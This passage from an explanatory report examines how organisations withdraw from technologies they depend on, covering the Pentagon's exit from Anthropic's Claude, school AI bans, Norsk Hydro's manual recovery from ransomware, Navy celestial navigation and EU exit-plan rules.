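It is slightly unclear whether the Pentagon has stopped using Claude entirely. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* quotes a flat statement that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". But when CNBC asked Michael on 20 November whether the Pentagon used Claude at all, he said it did not use it for war activities, its supply chain or the things Anthropic refused to do. This account comes from Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a repost and therefore a weak source. Michael's answer could leave room for some other use, or he may have been speaking loosely.

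The courts have not fully settled the dispute either. In August, a judge in California ruled for Anthropic on one of the two legal measures against it, but in September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that Anthropic has challenged the second ruling. Contractors that rely on Claude in government work face legal risk and disruption, although they had no part in the dispute. Michael himself said the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, whoever made it.

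### Bans in schools

The two largest school districts in the United States ordered withdrawals from generative AI in September 2026. Education Week reported that New York City had banned elementary and middle school pupils from using it, and that Los Angeles had announced a moratorium for all its pupils. Teachers can go back to teaching without these tools, as they did until a few years ago. But pupils may still use AI at home, where a school rule is hard to enforce.

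It is too early to judge either ban by its results. In its previous attempt, New York City blocked ChatGPT on school devices and networks in January 2023 but dropped the policy that May, when its schools chancellor wrote that the first reaction had overlooked what the technology could offer. So a school system can fairly easily stop using a tool that has only just appeared, but officials may change their minds before anyone learns whether stopping helped.

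### Going back to manual work

The Pentagon replaced one AI model with others, but Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company, had to manage with no working computer network. On 19 March 2019 criminals encrypted files across the company and demanded payment to unlock them. The BBC reported that the attack affected 22,000 computers at 170 sites in 40 countries. Hydro refused to pay and restored its systems from backups, which took months in some parts of the business.

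In the meantime its staff worked with pen and paper and ran machinery by hand. According to the BBC, some long-retired workers came back to help colleagues run production lines the old way. Their return illustrates how a company can lose a skill without noticing, and can sometimes recover it while the people who have it are still alive and willing to help.

Manual work suited some parts of Hydro better than others. Power production continued normally, and the smelters kept going with extra labour. A week after the attack, most of the division that shapes aluminium was back at 70 to 80 per cent of its usual output, but its unit for building systems was still almost at a standstill. By June the BBC put the cost at £45 million. Hydro had insurance but paid most of this itself. Manual work kept customers supplied while engineers rebuilt the network, but it was only meant to be temporary.

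The US Navy has tried to rebuild a manual skill before an emergency makes it necessary. Its academy at Annapolis stopped requiring students to learn celestial navigation in the late 1990s, when satellite navigation seemed to have made it obsolete. Celestial navigators measure the height of the sun or stars above the horizon with a sextant, then use the exact time and printed tables to work out the ship's position. The academy began teaching the method again in 2015, largely because an enemy might jam or attack the satellite system. Ryan Rogers, an officer in its navigation department, said that computers had been excellent but that the Navy had no backup.

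The Navy could restore the lessons fairly cheaply because the US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching celestial navigation, which its graduates needed for their licences. With a sextant and a clear sky, a good observer can find a ship's position to within a mile or two, but a satellite receiver is accurate to a few metres in any weather and also supplies the precise time to other equipment. Officers who learned celestial navigation in a classroom may also be slow at it under pressure, and a crew can only find out by navigating at sea with its receivers switched off.

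### What must an exit plan contain?

Since 17 January 2025, the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to have an exit strategy for every outside computing service that supports a critical or important function. A firm must be able to leave its supplier without disrupting its business, breaking other rules or giving its customers a worse service. The strategy must cover the end of the contract, the supplier's failure and a decline in the quality of its service.

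The Act requires each firm to identify alternatives and write a plan for moving the service and its data to another supplier or back in-house. The firm must also have measures to keep its business running during the move, and a contract that requires the old supplier to continue the service for an adequate transition period. More detailed rules under the Act require the plan to be realistic, rest on plausible scenarios and fit the contract's timetable.

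A withdrawal plan that otherwise looks sound can fail because it takes too long. Suppose 40 of a bank's programs use an outside service, and one team of engineers can move one program every two weeks, so moving them all will take 80 weeks. If the contract guarantees only one more year of service, the bank will lose access 28 weeks before it finishes. A second team would cut the time to 40 weeks, if the bank can find engineers who know the programs.

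The bank can make this calculation only if it knows about all 40 programs. The experience of the Pentagon and OpenAI suggests that a plan should start with a search for everyone who uses the service, including in unapproved ways. The plan should also specify how good the substitute has to be and how staff will judge it. The IRS needed years of comparing outputs to make that judgment. Someone must have the authority to begin the move before the old service has failed completely.

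Another EU law, the Data Act, makes it easier to leave a cloud provider. Since September 2025 customers have had the right to switch with no more than two months' notice, normally followed by a transition of up to 30 days. From January 2027 providers may not charge them for switching. But a right to switch means little if the customer has no other provider to move to. Sienicki and Sienicki add that a fallback must be independent enough of the failure it is meant to cover. If a bank's main and backup suppliers run on the same cloud service, one fault there could stop both.

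The Act also requires financial firms to test their exit plans "sufficiently" and review them periodically. It ties the amount of testing to a firm's size and risks but does not prescribe a method. Managers could talk through the plan in an afternoon and might discover that a contract has expired or that two departments are counting on the same engineers. Only moving a real service to the substitute, perhaps for a weekend, would show that the substitute gives different answers, runs too slowly or lacks a function that nobody had listed. Firms have a reason to avoid this test because it could disrupt service for customers. They seldom publish the results of either kind of test, so outsiders can't easily judge how many of the plans would work.

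### What do the cases share?

Five of the attempts have a known outcome:

| Attempt | Was a substitute ready? | Did anyone know all that the system did? | How long did it take? | Who bore the cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two core programs of the Master File | No, the IRS had to write it | Not at first | About nine years | The public |
| ChatGPT in Italy | Partly, and people could evade the block | No sign of it | Reversed after four weeks | Users and OpenAI |
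| GPT-4o | Yes, but some users rejected it | No | Reversed within days, completed after six months | Mostly users |
| Claude at the Pentagon | Not on classified systems | Apparently not | Just over seven months | The department, its contractors and Anthropic |
| Norsk Hydro's network | Manual work, which suited some units | Partly, with help from retired staff | Weeks for most output, months for some systems | Hydro and its insurers |

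The IRS took about nine years to replace two programs in its Master File, although anyone there could in principle read every instruction, but the Pentagon replaced Claude in months without anyone being able to fully explain how it works. One likely reason is that the new tax programs had to reproduce the old results almost exactly. An analyst who wants a summary of a report can accept many different summaries, and can give much the same request to another company's model. How hard a system is to replace may therefore depend more on how exactly its behaviour must be reproduced than on how well people understand its workings. Two cases cannot establish this, and the Pentagon was also under much stronger pressure to finish.

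Both organisations missed their deadlines, although they had legal authority, money and technical staff. In most of the cases, people discovered some of what the old system did for them only when they tried to remove it. The burden often fell on people who had not made the decision, such as Italian programmers, ChatGPT's users and military contractors. An authority may order withdrawal too readily if others bear the burden, or put it off for decades if it bears the whole burden itself.

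The known cases are probably not typical. An organisation that decides it could never manage without a system is unlikely to try withdrawing from it, so it leaves no failed attempt to study. Most of the known attempts also replaced one tool or supplier with another. The Pentagon moved from Claude to other large language models, GPT-4o's users moved to its successors, and the IRS replaced old code with new. Only Norsk Hydro had to do without a whole kind of technology, and it did so temporarily, with staff who remembered the earlier methods. If people had to stop using language models altogether, perhaps because every model had the same dangerous fault, switching suppliers would not help.
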